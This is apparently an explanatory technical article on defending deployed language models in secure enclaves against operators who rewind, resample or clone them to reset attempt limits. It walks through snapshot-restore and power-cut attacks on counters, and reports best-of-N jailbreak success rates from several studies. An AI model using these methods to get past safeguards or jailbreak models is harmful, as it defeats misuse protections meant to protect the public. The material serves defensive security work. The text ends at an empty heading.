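# Preventing operators from rewinding or resampling deployed AI models to evade safeguards

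## What are rewinding and resampling, and who could do them?

Rewinding an AI model means restoring a saved copy of the running system, so that it continues as though nothing had happened since the save. Resampling means drawing another answer from the model in the same or nearly the same situation. Both are ordinary operations. Engineers restore saved copies after crashes, and chat users resample when they press "retry". They matter for safety because some safeguards depend on history. For example, a system that locks after repeated attempts at misuse needs a record of those attempts. The operator, who controls the machine the model runs on, may be able to erase that record. An operator can be a cloud company, a customer with its own servers, or the developer's own staff. A user, who only sends requests, normally cannot erase the record.

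A hypothetical company runs a developer's proprietary model on its own servers. The developer delivers the model encrypted, and the machine decrypts it only inside an enclave, an area that the processor shields from the machine's owner. A safeguard inside the enclave screens every request and flags probable attempts at misuse. After three flagged requests, the model locks. Before sending anything, the company saves the machine's disk and memory. It then sends three forbidden requests, receives three refusals, and the model locks. When the company restores the saved copy, the count of flagged requests returns to zero, which gives the company three more tries. It can repeat this as often as it likes.

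Security researchers described almost the same trick years ago for password guessing. In *Defending against VM Rollback Attack*, Xia, Liu and colleagues consider a virtual machine (software that behaves like a separate computer) that blocks logins for a while after three wrong passwords, or erases its data after ten. Their attacker controls the hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines, and restores the machine's initial state after each guess, so the count of wrong passwords never reaches the limit. Whether this works as well against a language model depends on what the saved copy contains and whether the enclave will accept it.

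### What a saved copy contains

A saved copy of this kind is called a snapshot. Xia and colleagues divide a virtual machine's snapshot into the processor's registers, the contents of memory and the disk. For a deployed language model, sorting the same data by function is more useful.

| Part of the state | What it holds | What restoring an older copy undoes |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers that training produced, which determine how the model responds | Nothing from a conversation, because ordinary use does not change them; an older release can bring back weaknesses that the developer has since repaired |
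| Conversation | The requests and answers so far | Earlier refusals and suspicious requests, which no longer influence the next answer |
| Cached computation | Intermediate results for text the model has already processed | Nothing on its own, because the machine can recompute it from the text; keeping it makes a return to an earlier point cheap |
| Seed | The number from which the program computes the model's random choices | The last random draw, which the program will now repeat |
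| Safeguard records | The count of flagged requests, any lock, and the logs | The lock, and the evidence of the attempts |

A language model produces text in small pieces. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece, and the program picks one using random numbers derived from the seed. If the company restores everything, including the seed, and resends its first request word for word, it will get the same refusal as long as the calculation runs identically. *Memoir*, a 2011 paper by Parno, Lorch and colleagues, bases a defence for protected programs on this observation. Its snapshots include the encrypted state of the random-number generator, and a rolled-back program reveals nothing new so long as it receives the same input as before. That condition is hard to meet for a language model, because the company can change a word in its request. If the enclave draws a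 fresh seed each time it starts, the company can get a different response even without changing the request.

An operator might also want to restore some parts and keep others. Xia and colleagues warn that a hypervisor could combine the register values from an old snapshot with the memory and disk of a newer one, so their system computes a single fingerprint over all three and rejects any mixture. In the three-flag example, the operator would want to combine today's long, carefully prepared conversation with yesterday's count of zero.

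The parts may sit on different machines. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a service split between an API server and an inference server. The API server turns a prompt into tokens and handles most of the request logic. The inference server runs the model and is the only one to receive the weights. Protecting the inference server's state would do little to protect a count that the API server keeps.

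### Rollback, resampling, cloning and ordinary retries

In computer security, rewinding is called *rollback*. The operator restores an older, genuine state, and the system loses everything since then. Resampling need not erase anything. For example, a company that asks a model the same question twice, and accepts being flagged a second time, has resampled without rolling back. An operator can also combine the two. Rolling back after each attempt removes its consequences, such as a flag, so the operator can keep trying, and a model that usually refuses may comply on a later attempt.

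Cloning means starting two or more copies from one state, which then run separately. If the company starts ten copies of the locked-down model from its snapshot, each copy counts only its own flagged requests, so the company gets thirty before the last one locks, without rewinding any copy. *ROTE* (Matetic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017) treats cloning and rewinding as forms of the same attack, in which the adversary either feeds a program old stored data or runs several instances of it. The operator can clone a model with ordinary tools. Cloud platforms routinely move virtual machines between servers, and Xia and colleagues point out that a hypervisor can use that function to leave a copy running on each server.

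An ordinary retry by a user looks similar on the screen, but it leaves a record that the user can't remove. The request passes through the provider's servers, so the provider can count it, slow it down or suspend the account.

Chat products already offer a mild version of rewinding. In August 2025, Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 can now end a rare subset of conversations* announced that the two models could close a chat in extreme cases of persistently harmful or abusive messages. Anthropic developed the feature mainly as a precaution in case models have welfare that matters, and said it was also relevant to safeguards. After Claude ends a chat, the user cannot send new messages in it, but can immediately start another chat or edit an earlier message in the closed one and continue from there on a new branch. Anthropic allowed branching so that users would not lose long conversations they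 cared about.

The description of the tool given to the model overstates what the tool blocks. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (Ensign, Sleight and Fish, 2025) quotes it as saying that the tool will "prevent any further messages from being sent", but users can still send messages in branches of the closed thread. The paper also describes Auren, a subscription service built on Claude, where the model could block the user permanently or for a period it chose. This block applies to the user rather than to a single line of conversation, so editing an old message should not get around it.

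Conversation-ending is still in use. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) introduced rules on abusive behavior toward its models, effective from November 12, and Sood (2026), in *Anthropic is cracking down on people who bully Claude*, reports that Anthropic enforces them mainly by ending the conversation. A user who branches a conversation is not carrying out an operator attack, because the user rewinds only the conversation, with the provider's permission, and the provider's other records remain unchanged, whereas the company in the three-flag example rewinds the records too.

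### Enclaves, attestation and sealing

Encryption has long protected data on disk and data crossing a network. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains that data in use is still exposed, because a running program's data sits readable in memory, open to the operating system, the hypervisor and anyone with privileged access to the machine. An enclave, also known as a trusted execution environment, removes most of this exposure. The processor blocks all other software, including the operating system, from accessing the enclave's memory, and disables the debugging functions that would let an administrator watch or alter the program.

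Hiding the program creates a new problem, since someone at a distance has to know which program is hidden. Attestation solves it. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the code it has loaded and signs a statement containing that fingerprint, using a key that outsiders can trace to the manufacturer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design document for running models this way, sets out how a developer can use attestation to release a model's weights:

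1. The weights arrive on the machine encrypted, and a separate key server holds the decryption key.
2. The enclave sends the key server an attestation statement, which includes a temporary public key.
3. The key server checks that the fingerprint belongs to an approved program.
4. It encrypts the decryption key so that only this enclave can open it, and sends it back.

The operator relays all these messages but cannot read the secrets in them. If the approved program contains the three-flag lock, the operator cannot get a working model without the lock, because changing the program would change its fingerprint and the key server would not release the key.

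Chips that run large models need attestation, just as the main processor does. *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), from Hazy Research at Stanford, describes a working chat system in which the user's machine requires attestation from both the processor and an NVIDIA H100 accelerator before sending anything. Each message then carries a nonce, a number used once. This prevents replay attacks, in which an attacker records a message and sends it again to a program whose memory is intact. Parno and colleagues distinguish replay from rollback, in which the attacker returns the program's own memory to an earlier state, erasing its record of the nonces received since then.

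An enclave loses its memory when it stops, so it must save any state it needs later to a disk that the operator controls. To seal this state before writing it, the enclave encrypts it with a key that the processor will provide again only to the same code, usually on the same processor, and adds an authentication code that reveals any alteration. The operator cannot read the sealed file, or change a count of three to zero without detection.

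The operator can, however, keep yesterday's file, which passes every check because the enclave wrote it, it decrypts with the right key, and its authentication code is correct. Parno and colleagues call such a snapshot "internally consistent and cryptographically sound". Sealing proves that a state is genuine, but not that it is fresh, meaning the latest one. Writing the date inside the file helps little because the restarted enclave would have to compare it with a clock, and Xia and colleagues note that the hypervisor controls the machine's clock. A serial number fails for a similar reason, since the restarted enclave has no record of which number to expect. The enclave needs something outside the file to compare with, such as a monotonic counter, which is a protected number that can go up but never down.

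Attestation does not show whether an enclave started from a current file or a stale one. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) defines the guarantee of a trusted computer as assurance that an output came from running a given program on a given input. An enclave that starts from a stale file satisfies that definition, because it correctly runs the approved program on input that includes an old count.

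Strackx and Piessens write in *Ariadne* that hardware of this kind gives strong isolation "while the system is up and running", so the company in the example cannot overwrite a live enclave's memory with an old copy. It has to stop the enclave and start it from an earlier state, either a sealed file or a snapshot taken with the platform's own suspend function. If the developer kept the count only in the enclave's memory, the company could clear it more easily, by switching the machine off and on.

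Restarts can't realistically be forbidden altogether, because machines crash and lose power, and cloud operators suspend and move them for maintenance. A protected program therefore needs state continuity, which means that it always resumes from its latest state and can still resume after an ordinary crash. Xia and colleagues found legitimate restarts hard to distinguish from malicious ones, since the platform performs the same steps in both. Some earlier systems had disabled suspending and resuming, but this also disabled the maintenance functions that depend on them. Xia and colleagues instead logged every start and stop in a tamper-resistant record, so that the virtual machine's owner could notice when one snapshot had been started suspiciously often. The log exposes an attacker who keeps restarting a snapshot to guess a password, but possibly only after a guess has succeeded.

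### Proprietary models on other people's machines

The setting in the example is now a commercial one. NVIDIA's *Confidential Computing for AI* describes a problem its customers have with running proprietary frontier models on infrastructure that the models' owners do not trust. The problem arises particularly in healthcare and finance, where data rules may prevent a company from sending records to an outside service. NVIDIA has published a reference design in which the developer ships the fully encrypted model to the customer's premises and, according to NVIDIA, keeps exclusive control of the weights.

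NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists companies that use the technology. Dell and the AI company SpaceXAI use it for proprietary models on customers' own premises, and Deepgram and Fortanix use it for voice models in regulated industries. An example from the cloud is Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which handles requests to Apple's AI features on servers and, according to Google Cloud, runs on Google's infrastructure. These are vendors' accounts of their own products, but they are good evidence that the arrangement exists.

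The published designs are weaker evidence about rollback, because they aim to keep a model secret rather than to prevent its stored state from being reset. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists what the reference design protects against, chiefly administrators who try to read memory or copy unencrypted weights, and what it does not cover, including physical attacks, side channels (leaks through such things as timing) and a compromised administrator of the key server. Rollback and cloning appear on neither list, nor among the threats that Pattern Labs and Anthropic discuss, which mostly concern theft of weights or user data. These omissions don't show that the products are vulnerable, since a vendor may protect stored state without advertising it, and a deployment with no attempt limit has no count to reset.

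### What each party can do

A user can retry or reword a prompt, branch a conversation, and perhaps open a second account. Whoever runs the service can see all of this, and none of it touches the stored state.

A cloud host can do much more. NVIDIA's division of responsibilities has the platform operator run the physical machine, the storage, the network and the environment that launches the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that cloud staff have administrative controls for shutting down, duplicating or reconfiguring a machine. A host could use these powers to roll back or clone a model. But if messages are encrypted between the user and the enclave, the host cannot read what the model says, so it may gain nothing from rewinding the model unless it poses as a user or works with one. Some hosts also restrict their own employees. Amazon designed its Nitro servers to rule out operator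 access, and the security firm NCC Group has examined that claim.

The on-premises customer is the more worrying case because it is both operator and user. It writes the requests, reads the answers and owns the disk. The developer also knows the least about this customer. NVIDIA's design denies the model provider access to the customer's infrastructure, stored data and operational logs, with good reason, since the customer's data may be confidential. But a developer who cannot see the requests cannot keep the tally of flagged ones at its own offices unless the customer agrees to some form of reporting. The same is true of a proposal in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* to prevent misuse by building enforcement into the computation itself, without reading users' chats. Protecting privacy in this way puts the safeguard,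 and therefore its records, on the machine of the party it is meant to restrain.

When a developer runs its own service, its staff are operators too. Staff with enough authority don't need to rewind anything, because they can approve a version of the program that has no lock or change the rules by which the key server releases the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic observe that anyone allowed to edit those rules can in effect decrypt the model. In their example, an attacker takes over a developer's cloud administrator account, finds the encrypted weights in storage, makes a simple edit to gain permission to use the key, and decrypts the weights.

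Anyone who has the decrypted weights can bypass every protection of this kind. The lock, the count and the seed are part of the program around the model, and the weights will run under any compatible program. Someone with the weights can load them on another machine with software that keeps no count, choose a new seed for every sample, run as many copies as the hardware allows, and retrain the model to refuse less. Protection against rewinding therefore makes sense only for a model whose weights stay encrypted outside the enclave, which excludes models that anyone can download.

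This condition is also hard for the developer to meet. Unless training takes place in an enclave, readable weights exist somewhere in the company before the first encrypted copy leaves it. For models with dangerous capabilities, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest denying even the owner access to readable weights, either by destroying the readable copies once the encrypted ones are ready or by moving the final stages of training inside an enclave.

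## How much does an operator gain by asking again?

In the three-flag example, every restored snapshot gives the company three more tries. What those tries are worth depends on p, the probability that a single try produces a harmful answer. If p stays the same and the tries are independent, one try fails with probability 1 − p, and N tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one harmful answer is therefore:

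1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose the model complies with a forbidden request once in a thousand tries (p = 0.001). With three tries, the company's chance of success is only about 0.3%. If it restores the snapshot 333 times, it gets about a thousand tries, and its chance rises to 63%. With 5,000 tries, the chance is over 99%. A 99.9% refusal rate therefore offers almost no protection against someone who can keep rewinding the model.

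The formula overstates the gain if the tries are not independent. In the extreme case, two draws with the same request and the same seed count as one. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, uses the same model of independent trials to estimate how often a model fails when sent an identical prompt many times. Broadwater calls independence a practical approximation, because shared state or rate limits in a live service can make the answers correlated. Rewinding probably brings the tries closer to independence, since each one starts from the same state, with no earlier refusals in the conversation.

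### Some requests are much harder than others

The formula describes one request, and p varies widely between requests. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) sent 159 harmful requests to several leading models, up to 10,000 times each, and ranked the requests by how many tries they took. The correlations between different models' rankings were typically between 0.6 and 0.8, so some requests seem to need more tries whichever model receives them. The requests came from HarmBench, a public test set that most of the studies below also use.

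The Beta distribution is a convenient way to describe such a spread. It has two parameters, a and b, and gives each value of p between 0 and 1 a weight proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1). Dividing by the Beta function, B(a, b), makes the weights add up to one. The average of the distribution is a/(a + b).

To find the average chance that N tries all fail, one multiplies (1 − p)^N by the weight of each p and integrates from 0 to 1. The extra factor only raises the exponent of (1 − p) from b − 1 to b + N − 1, so the integral is again a Beta function, B(a, b + N). The average chance of success is then:

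1 − B(a, b + N)/B(a, b)

For large N, the share of requests that remain unbroken after N tries is roughly a constant times N^(−a). If a is 0.5, for example, halving that share takes four times as many tries. If every request had the same chance p of succeeding on each try, the chance that all N tries fail would shrink much faster, at an exponential rate.

The table compares two sets of requests that look the same on a single try. In one, every request has p = 1%. In the other, p follows Beta(0.5, 50), which also averages about 1%.

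| Tries | Success if every p is 1% | Success if p follows Beta(0.5, 50) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.8% |
| 100 | 63% | 42% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 78% |
| 10,000 | practically 100% | 93% |

The difference comes from the hardest requests. Under Beta(0.5, 50), about 8% of requests have a p below one in 10,000, and a thousand tries at each will succeed on fewer than a tenth of them. An operator who wants any harmful answer can pick an easy request and succeed quickly, but one who wants a particular answer may face a request that takes tens of thousands of tries.

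Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, show that this behaviour does not depend on the exact shape of the Beta distribution. Under mild conditions, the average failure rate falls as N^(−a) if and only if the distribution of p behaves like p^(a−1) close to zero, whatever it does elsewhere. They tested this on the data of Hughes and colleagues. Failures fell exponentially for each request, as the simple formula predicts, while the average over requests followed a power law for most models. The exception was Llama 3 8B, whose average failure rate fell faster than a power law. Every request to it succeeded within the permitted number of tries, so no group of very hard requests slowed the average down.

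### Predicting a thousand tries from a hundred

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned the Beta formula into SABER, a method for forecasting how a model holds up over thousands of tries without running them all. They tested it on the same 159 HarmBench requests with two models, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Three automated attackers altered the requests, and two judges (models that decide whether an answer is harmful) scored the answers, which gave 12 combinations of attacker, model and judge. For each combination, the researchers drew 10,000 samples per request, so they knew the real success rate at 1,000 tries. They then used SABER to predict that rate from only 100 of the samples per request.

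SABER first counts how many of the 100 tries succeeded on each request, and finds the a and b that make those counts most likely. It then multiplies the share of requests still unbroken after 100 tries by (100/1,000)^a. If 40% were still unbroken and a were 0.5, the multiplier would be about 0.32, and SABER would predict that 13% remain unbroken after 1,000 tries. Starting from the observed share, instead of computing everything from a and b, makes the forecast less sensitive to a poor fit.

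SABER's predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which puts each request's observed success rate p into 1 − (1 − p)^N and averages the results, was off by 12.04 points. It does badly because a request with no successes in 100 tries gets a p of exactly zero, so the method predicts that it will never succeed, no matter how many more tries are made. In one combination with GPT-4.1-mini, the actual success rate at 1,000 tries was 92.6%. The simpler method predicted 77.2% and SABER predicted 89.4%.

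The Beta distribution passed a statistical test of fit in nine of the 12 combinations, was borderline in one, and failed in two. The forecasts for the two failures were off by only 0.5 and 2.3 points, but the borderline case had the largest error, about 6 points.

SABER can also estimate how many tries an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. For one attacker against Llama-3.1-8B, it used data from 200 tries per request to predict that breaking 95% of the requests would take about 466 tries per request. The actual number was 484.

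In the same experiments, one attacker had a lower success rate than another against GPT-4.1-mini on the first try but overtook it by the fifteenth. A developer who tests each attack only once could therefore misjudge which is the greater threat from an operator who can rewind.

The remaining errors in SABER's forecasts tend to be underestimates, which are worse than overestimates in a safety test. Feng and colleagues tested SABER on only one set of requests and with at most 1,000 tries, but an operator with its own hardware could make many more. They left out the most expensive models of the time, such as GPT-5.2, because of the cost. The fitted a and b also apply to only one combination of attacker, model and judge, so a developer has to fit them again for its own model.

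The Beta model also implies that every request succeeds eventually, because no request has a p of exactly zero. Feng and colleagues suggest an extension in which some fraction of requests is unbreakable, so the success rate levels off below 100%. Testing can't easily distinguish an unbreakable request from one with a very small p. If 10,000 tries on a request all fail, its p could still be about 0.0003, because a request with that p would fail 10,000 times in a row about 5% of the time.

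### Repeating a request and rewording it

Resampling in the strict sense means sending the same words again. Most published figures, including the best-known ones from Hughes and colleagues, instead measure many tries with a different version of the request each time. After 10,000 varied tries per request, Hughes and colleagues had obtained harmful answers from GPT-4o for 89% of the requests and from Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 78%. After 100 tries, the figures were already 49% and 41%. Asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet once, in plain words, had worked for 0.6% of the requests.

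Those were leading models in 2024. A 2025 version of the paper by Hughes and colleagues also reports success against o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI. *Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that repeated tries also helped against smaller, open models. On one model, a defence that stopped 99.8% of single tries still failed on 12 of 100 harmful requests within 100 tries. None of these studies tested the strongest models of 2026, so the percentages should not be read as estimates for those models, and how much an operator gains by asking them repeatedly is still unknown.

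Hughes and colleagues also separated the effect of repeating a request from the effect of varying it. They sent each request 500 times unchanged and compared the results with 500 varied tries. On three leading models, the varied tries succeeded for 24%, 56% and 68% of the requests, which was 3.5, 22 and 3.5 times as many as plain repetition. Plain repetition therefore succeeded for roughly 7%, 2.5% and 19%. That is a real gain over asking once, but most of the success in the headline figures depends on changing the prompt.

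Changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are, helps separate the effect of repeating a prompt from the effect of varying it. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable next piece of text, so repeating a request should change nothing. Hughes and colleagues found almost no gain from 500 plain repetitions at that setting, except on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Varied prompts still worked at temperature 0, though over 10,000 tries their success rate was lower than at temperature 1, by between 0.7 points (Claude 3 Opus) and 27.7 points (Gemini 1.5 Pro). Removing a model's randomness, for instance by fixing its seed, would therefore stop an operator who only repeats the same request but not one who rewords it.

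Varying a prompt and repeating it also work together. Hughes and colleagues took prompts that had succeeded once and sent each one 100 more times at temperature 1. The prompts succeeded again only 15% to 46% of the time, depending on the model, so a varied prompt often succeeds partly by chance. An operator that has found a prompt that succeeds 30% of the time no longer needs to vary it, because ten repetitions have a 97% chance of producing at least one harmful answer.

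Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) found in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* that drawing many answers from the same prompt raised attack success by up to 37 percentage points with the same amount of computation. Most published attacks use nearly all their computation to improve a prompt and then draw a single answer. They tested four open models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ on larger models.

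### How often does a refusal change with the seed?

The cleanest way to measure the effect of resampling alone is to change only the seed and keep the request and all the settings fixed. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, did this with four open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received 876 harmful prompts, five times at each of four temperatures, with a different seed each time. A judge sorted the answers into refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. At temperature 1, the five answers to a prompt fell into more than one category for 13% to 24% of prompts, depending on the model. At temperature 0, this happened for 5% to 12% of prompts.

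The seed has an effect even at temperature 0. Larsen gives two causes but could not cleanly separate them. One is variation in the model's own answers, probably from tiny rounding differences in the graphics chips' arithmetic, which can change the model's choice between two almost equally likely pieces of text. The other is inconsistency in the judge. For nine prompts, one model gave exactly the same answer five times, and the judge still sorted the five copies into different groups.

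These percentages overstate how often a refusal turns into real help, because they include changes between a refusal and a partial answer. Counting all 20 answers to each prompt, Larsen found a change for about 25% of prompts on average, but only 11% when partial answers counted as refusals. Answers were by far the least stable for requests for copyrighted text, and nearly always stable for requests about self-harm. Much of the instability therefore seems to come from borderline requests, where models have no clear rule to follow, and less from the requests that an attempt limit would mainly be meant to stop.

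Larsen also estimated how many tries it takes to get full compliance. In 454 of about 3,500 prompt-model pairs, at least one of the 20 answers complied fully, and among those 454 the median expected number of tries was only two. However, 20 answers will rarely include a compliant one when p is one in a thousand. For the pairs with no full compliance, the experiment therefore cannot distinguish a model that would comply on the thousandth try from one that never would. Rewinding makes the most difference at these low values of p.

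### What an attempt limit buys

An attempt limit caps N, the number of tries. If the operator gets k tries, and each has a chance of at most p of succeeding, then the chance that any of them succeeds is at most kp, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances. With k = 3 and p = 0.001, the operator's chance is at most 0.3%.

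This bound does not require the tries to be independent. It holds even if the operator learns from each refusal and improves its next prompt, as long as p is the highest chance of success it can reach on any try. How p varies across requests also doesn't matter much. For a request picked at random from either set in the table above, three tries succeed at most about 3% of the time, because the average p is about 1% in both. The success rates for the two sets differ much only after many tries, which the limit rules out.

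Rewinding removes the cap. After R restores, the operator has had (R + 1)k tries, and the bound becomes (R + 1)kp. In the example, the bound reaches 100% after 333 restores and no longer guarantees anything.

Even a limit on tries that no one can reset is of little use when p, the chance that a single try succeeds, is large. An operator whose prompt works nine times in ten will usually need only one try. With p = 0.3, three tries give the operator about a two in three chance of succeeding at least once. Keeping that chance below 1% requires p to be below one in 300. To be 95% confident that p is that low for a single prompt, a developer would need to see about 900 failures in a row, and would still know little about other prompts the operator might use.

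The bound also depends on an accurate estimate of p, which usually comes from an automated judge. The judge's mistakes accumulate over many tries, just as the model's do. A judge that wrongly marks one refusal in 10,000 as harmful has a 63% chance of reporting at least one false success in 10,000 tries. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that human labellers agreed with one automated judge on only 1,437 of the 6,642 answers it had marked as harmful. Four other judges, tested on a balanced selection of these answers, did little better than chance on average. They would do better on ordinary answers, since this selection leaves out all the obvious refusals. But an attack with many tries selects answers in much the same way, because it continues until a judge marks one as harmful.

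Such errors make p look too high, so some published success rates overstate what an operator would gain. The 2024 figures are less likely to be inflated than most because Hughes and colleagues checked every flagged answer by hand. The SABER figures depend more on the choice of judge. For one attacker against Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate at 1,000 tries was 98% under one judge and 88% under the other.

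A judge that misses harmful answers is more dangerous, because the developer will underestimate p and set the limit too high. The safeguard that counts attempts can also miss forbidden requests while the model is in use. If it flags only half of them, a limit of three flags allows about six tries on average, and an operator that learns which requests go unflagged can repeat those without limit.

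## How does a counter in trusted hardware stop an old state from being restored?

A sealed file alone does not prove that it is the latest version, so the enclave checks it against a monotonic counter. On a single machine, this counter is usually in a security chip or a protected area of flash memory.

### Matching the file to the counter

The basic check has four steps:

1. When the state changes, the enclave increases the counter and writes the new value into the state.
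2. It seals the state, including the number, and gives the file to the operator to store.
3. When it restarts, it opens the file that the operator supplies and compares the number inside with the hardware counter.
4. If the numbers match, it continues. If they differ, it refuses to run.

Suppose the counter stands at 10 when the company in the three-flag example saves its copy. The file contains the number 10 and a count of zero flags. Each of the next three forbidden requests produces a new file, and the last one contains the number 13, a count of three flags and a lock. If the company restores the old file, the enclave compares the file's 10 with the counter's 13 and does not run. The company cannot change the 10 to a 13 without breaking the seal. The enclave will run only with the latest file, in which the model is locked.

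*Reinforcing Secure Live Migration through Verifiable State Management* (2025) describes existing systems that work this way on SGX, Intel's enclave technology. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (Wilde, Briongos and colleagues, 2026) adds the same check to the firmware of processors built on RISC-V, an open design, because commercial enclaves rarely offer such counters. The firmware also records the latest version of each program in protected memory and blocks older versions from starting. For a language model, such a record would stop the company from reinstalling an earlier release with a weaker safeguard.

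### What happens if the machine crashes halfway

The enclave cannot increase the counter and save the file at the same instant, so a crash between the two steps can cause problems whichever comes first.

If the enclave increases the counter first, the power may fail after the counter goes from 10 to 11 but before file 11 reaches the disk. The newest file is then number 10, the counter can't go back, and the enclave will refuse every file from then on. Real systems have this weakness. *CRISP* (Hartono, Brito and Fetzer, 2024) describes a storage system for SGX that cannot restart after a crash at certain points and needs a fresh environment.

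*Rollbaccine* (2025) distinguishes between *rollback detection*, which prevents a program from running on stale data but may leave it unable to recover after an attack, and *rollback resistance*, which also recovers enough data for the program to continue. Detection would be enough to enforce the three-flag limit, because a model that won't start can't give harmful answers. But few customers would pay for a model that a power cut can disable permanently. If the developer resets the counter for every customer who reports a crash, a dishonest customer can evade the limit by falsely reporting one.

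The enclave can instead save first. It seals its current state together with the incoming request under the next number, 11, then increases the counter and processes the request. If it crashes before increasing the counter, file 10 still matches the counter, and the enclave can restart from it.

This order protects against accidental crashes but not against an operator who causes crashes on purpose. The company sends request A, waits for file 11 to reach the disk, and cuts the power before the counter increases. It restarts from file 10, sends request B, and collects another file 11. After a hundred rounds, it has a hundred valid files with the same number and count of flags, each containing a different request. It then lets the counter reach 11 and loads the files one at a time. Each file's number matches the counter, so the enclave processes all hundred requests as though each were the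 first.

A scheme that survives crashes therefore has to allow the enclave to repeat its last request, but prevent the operator from substituting another one.

### Memoir: storing a fingerprint of every request

Parno and colleagues solved this problem in Memoir by replacing the counter with a summary of all past requests. The summary is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes unpredictably if any part of the data changes. It starts at zero, and each new request r_n updates it:

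H_n = Hash(H_(n−1) ‖ r_n)

The symbol ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. Each value is computed from the one before, so H_n depends on every request so far and on their order, yet it takes up only 20 bytes of protected memory.

Memoir handles a request as follows:

1. Ordinary software on the machine, which the enclave does not trust, writes the request to disk beside the latest snapshot and passes both to the enclave.
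2. The enclave checks that the hash in the snapshot matches the one in protected memory.
3. It updates the hash in protected memory to include the new request.
4. It processes the request and returns the answer with a new snapshot, which contains the new hash.

If the machine crashes after step 3, protected memory already contains H_n, but the disk has only the previous snapshot and the request r_n. After the restart, the software supplies the snapshot and the request to the enclave. The enclave combines the snapshot's hash with the request, finds that the result equals H_n, and processes the request again. If the company supplies a different request, the result doesn't match H_n and the enclave rejects it.

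Step 3 has to come before step 4 to prevent a timing attack. Parno and colleagues consider a password checker that takes longer when the password is wrong. If the checker updated protected memory only at the end, an attacker could wait until a correct password would have produced an answer, then cut the power before the update. The attacker would know that the guess was wrong, but the checker would have no record of it. A similar attack would probably work on a language model, since a refusal is often much shorter than a full answer.

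Parno and colleagues rejected another design for the same reason. In it, the enclave would return its answer encrypted and decrypt it only after the operator had agreed to record the request. The operator could not read the encrypted answer but could see its length and how long it took, and use these to decide whether to record the request.

One program built to demonstrate Memoir is similar to the three-flag lock. It releases a secret when given a short password, but after three wrong attempts it accepts only a long, hard-to-guess one. Entering the long password makes the short one usable again. A model could have a similar lock, with the developer keeping the long password.

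Parno and colleagues also proved that Memoir's protocols preserve state continuity, and a computer checked the 5,816 steps of the proofs. The proofs assume that the isolation works and that nobody physically attacks the hardware. Memoir also needs a program that gives the same answer whenever it repeats a request from the same state.

### Ariadne: three tries at a PIN

Ariadne (Strackx and Piessens, 2016) uses an ordinary counter. The enclave saves its state and the incoming request before processing anything, as in the save-first order. It increases the counter twice whenever it recovers from a restart, to stop the operator from collecting several files with the same number.

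Their example is a program that protects a secret with a PIN and allows three tries. If no tries are left, it refuses. A correct PIN resets the tries to three and releases the secret, while a wrong one subtracts a try. The table follows this program through a deliberate power cut, starting with the counter at 10. The recovery saves the file again before each of the two counter increases, so that a usable file is always on disk.

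| Event | File written | Hardware counter | Tries left in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program is running and has received no guesses | None | 10 | 3 |
| The operator enters 1111, and the enclave saves it | File 11: three tries, guess 1111 | 10 | 3 |
| The enclave increases the counter | None | 11 | 3 |
| The enclave tests 1111 and reports that it is wrong | None | 11 | 2 |
| The operator enters 2222, and the enclave saves it | File 12: two tries, guess 2222 | 11 | 2 |
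| The operator cuts the power | None | 11 | Lost |
| The enclave restarts, rejects file 12 and accepts file 11 | None | 11 | 3 |
| The enclave saves file 11's contents again and increases the counter | File 12: three tries, guess 1111 | 12 | 3 |
| It does the same once more | File 13: three tries, guess 1111 | 13 | 3 |
| The enclave tests 1111 again and reports that it is wrong | None | 13 | 2 |

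The count briefly returns to three, but the enclave must retest the old guess before it accepts a new one. This leaves the operator with two tries, as before the power cut. The operator has learned nothing about 2222, because the enclave never tested it.

Without the second increase, the operator could get extra guesses. Suppose recovery increased the counter only once. After the power cut, the operator restarts from file 11. The counter goes to 12, the enclave tests 1111 again, and two tries are left. The operator then enters 3333, waits for the enclave to save it in a file numbered 13 with two tries left, and cuts the power again. The counter is still at 12, so the old file containing 2222 now matches. The operator loads it, the counter goes to 13, and the enclave tests 2222. After another power cut, the operator loads the file containing 3333, which also matches, and the enclave tests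 that guess. The operator has now tested three wrong PINs and still has one try left. By saving up more files in this way, it could test as many PINs as it liked.

With two increases, the counter is at 13 when the first recovery finishes, so the file 12 containing 2222 can never match the counter again. There is also only one file numbered 13. The enclave wrote it while the counter stood at 12, and only this run was active at that value, because it had raised the counter to 12 and had not stopped since. If the machine crashes between the two increases, at least one file still matches the counter, and the next recovery starts the procedure over. This works if only one copy of the enclave is running.

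### The same steps for the three-flag model

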